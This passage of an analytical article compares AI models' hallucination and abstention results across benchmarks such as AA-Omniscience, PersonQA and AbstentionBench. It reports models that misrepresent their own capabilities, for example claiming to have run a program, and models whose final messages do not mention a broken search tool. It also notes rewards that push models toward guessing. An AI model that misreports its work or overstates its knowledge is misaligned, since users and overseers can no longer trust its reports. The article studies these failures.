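| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it | 69% | 11% |
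| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| SimpleQA's F-score, applied to these answers | 72% | 72% |

Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Fable ranks first on accuracy, Carbon ranks first on net score, and the two are roughly tied on F-score. If each right answer earns one point, the two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.54 points. A lawyer checking citations would probably want a much larger penalty, which favors Carbon, while someone looking for ideas to verify later might prefer Fable.

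The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't necessarily the best either. Argon's hallucination rate was 4% and its net score was outside the top three, which together imply that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon ranked first on net score, and Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

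Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. It would then get 69% right, get 22% wrong and decline 9%. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, although it gave no more wrong answers than before. This affects the company's overall ranking of models, because its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For Fable, the gain in accuracy and the loss from the higher hallucination rate would almost cancel out.

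### A newer version can guess more

Claude Fable 5 had already shown the same pattern in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that the model had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th for avoiding wrong answers. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) quotes its hallucination rate as 48%.

Fable 5.1, which followed in September, appears to have guessed more. Jackson and colleagues' results page lists its accuracy as 67% and its net score as 43 on the older version of the test. That implies it answered 24% of the questions wrongly, or 73% of those it didn't get right. The settings for the two models may have differed, but Anthropic reports a similar change in its own tests. Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. Fable is the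 public version of Mythos, with stricter safeguards, so the two sets of results probably reflect the same change in the underlying model.

Those safeguards make independent scores harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. If a classifier flagged a prompt, the system either refused it or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 results "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement. Since the test includes health and software questions, some refusals could be safety refusals and some answers could come from another model, but the scores don't measure how often this happened.

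### OpenAI's reports from o3 to GPT-6

OpenAI reported a similar rise in wrong answers in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, consists of closed-book questions about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong. o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong, while the smaller o4-mini got 36% right and 48% wrong.

OpenAI suggested that o3 made more claims, and so more accurate and inaccurate ones, but said that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result partly to the smaller model's more limited knowledge. The figures for o3 fit the first explanation reasonably well. o3 attempted about 92% of the questions, compared with 63% for o1. For every hundred questions, it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1, as expected if it had started attempting questions that o1 left unanswered because of low confidence.

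Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers is a plausible reason o3 became more willing to answer, since Shi and colleagues found that it almost eliminated refusals in smaller models. But OpenAI didn't publish a version of o3 trained with a different reward, so the system card has no comparison that could confirm this.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with far fewer errors. OpenAI measured factual claims in responses to real ChatGPT requests, with web browsing available.

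| Model | Claims that were false | Responses with a major false claim | True claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These figures imply that false claims fell from about 1.1 per response with o3 to 0.3 with gpt-5-thinking, while true claims fell by only 0.5. Shorter or less informative responses therefore explain little of the drop in false claims. On SimpleQA, by contrast, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini mainly because it declined to answer about half the questions.

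OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on its own knowledge. The table's results with browsing on don't show how much each kind of training helped, because a model reduces its share of false claims whether it looks up the correct date or has learned to leave out a doubtful one.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a harder set of requests, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI gives the figures only in a chart and warns that they don't represent error rates in ordinary use.

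The way OpenAI selected these conversations may exaggerate the improvement. If two equally accurate models make different mistakes, a test built from conversations where users caught the older model in an error will make the newer one look better, because it leaves out many of the conversations where the newer model errs. If users flagged some of the errors while talking to Sol, this bias favors Astra in the comparison between the two. If they were all talking to older models, it favors both Sol and Astra.

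### A hallucination rate that changed twice in a day

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. This is the most prominent figure for Astra, but it probably measures false claims the model makes about itself, not errors about the world. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, beside tests of whether a model exceeds its authority. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores. A model that claims to have run a program when it hasn't would do badly on such a test, even if its factual knowledge were excellent.

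The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's rate began at 4.2%, dropped to 2% later that day and was back at 4.2% by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run, though two points is about half of Astra's 4.2% rate.

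Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. That number would help readers judge how much of the change could be due to chance. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

### Questions that have no good answer

A test with only answerable questions can't show whether a model recognises unanswerable ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or need information more recent than the model's training data.

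Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and that models tuned for step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse than comparable models without that tuning. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers most often train reasoning. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. As with o3, the drop may come from rewarding only right answers.

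These results describe models from 2025 and earlier, so they may not hold for reasoning models in general. Developers can change the rewards, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so this result shows more willingness to decline unfamiliar questions without testing whether the model declines unanswerable ones.

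One test in the Astra system card is closer to the missing-information case. OpenAI gave models a broken search tool and a task that would normally need a web search, then counted the final messages that didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model leave out that it lacks information. But a broken tool produces an obvious error, unlike a false premise, so the improvement may not extend to the other questions in *AbstentionBench*.

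### Why a better score seldom identifies the remedy

The numbers of correct answers and refusals can suggest whether a new model became more cautious or got better at answering, but not what caused the change. The model could know more because it had more pretraining data, a larger network or new facts in its tuning examples, and it could recall more of what it knows because of tuning or more time to think.

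Developers rarely publish enough to decide between these. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes the training data as diverse and filtered, and says that its alignment work ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A reader can't tell how many examples taught the model to decline, which questions they contained or how heavily wrong answers were penalized. Even if OpenAI published all of this, comparing Astra with Sol wouldn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the models differ in several ways.

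Updates to a single model seem to offer a cleaner comparison. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, from August. The new version's responses to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter.

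This result is surprising because shorter answers in the method trials usually contained a smaller share of false claims. Perhaps the update removed qualifications that had kept claims accurate, or training for a different tone reduced accuracy in some other way. The update changed length and tone together, and OpenAI published the error rates only in a chart, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the model less accurate. The comparison does show that an update can make a model less accurate within three weeks, under the same name.

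Search tools create a different problem, because better retrieval can reduce errors without any change in the model's weights. AA-Omniscience avoids this by testing models without tools, but that makes its scores less useful for judging products that normally search the web.

Public test questions can also end up in the training data, as may have happened with TruthfulQA. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991. If developers had trained extensively on the public questions, models should have scored higher on them, so this is good evidence that memorised test answers don't explain the rankings. SimpleQA has no private questions to compare with, so a high score on it is harder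 to trust.

The private questions can't rule out the possibility that a developer tuned a model on thousands of similar questions, each with one short answer and the option to decline, without using any from the test. Such a model would do well on both public and private questions but might still invent details when asked for a speech or a biography. Checking for this would require testing the same model in several formats before and after tuning. Outsiders can run such tests on Olmo 3 because its intermediate versions are public, but commercial developers seldom release theirs.

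The models change faster than outsiders could run tests of this kind. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* already lists results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors to two of the models compared here.
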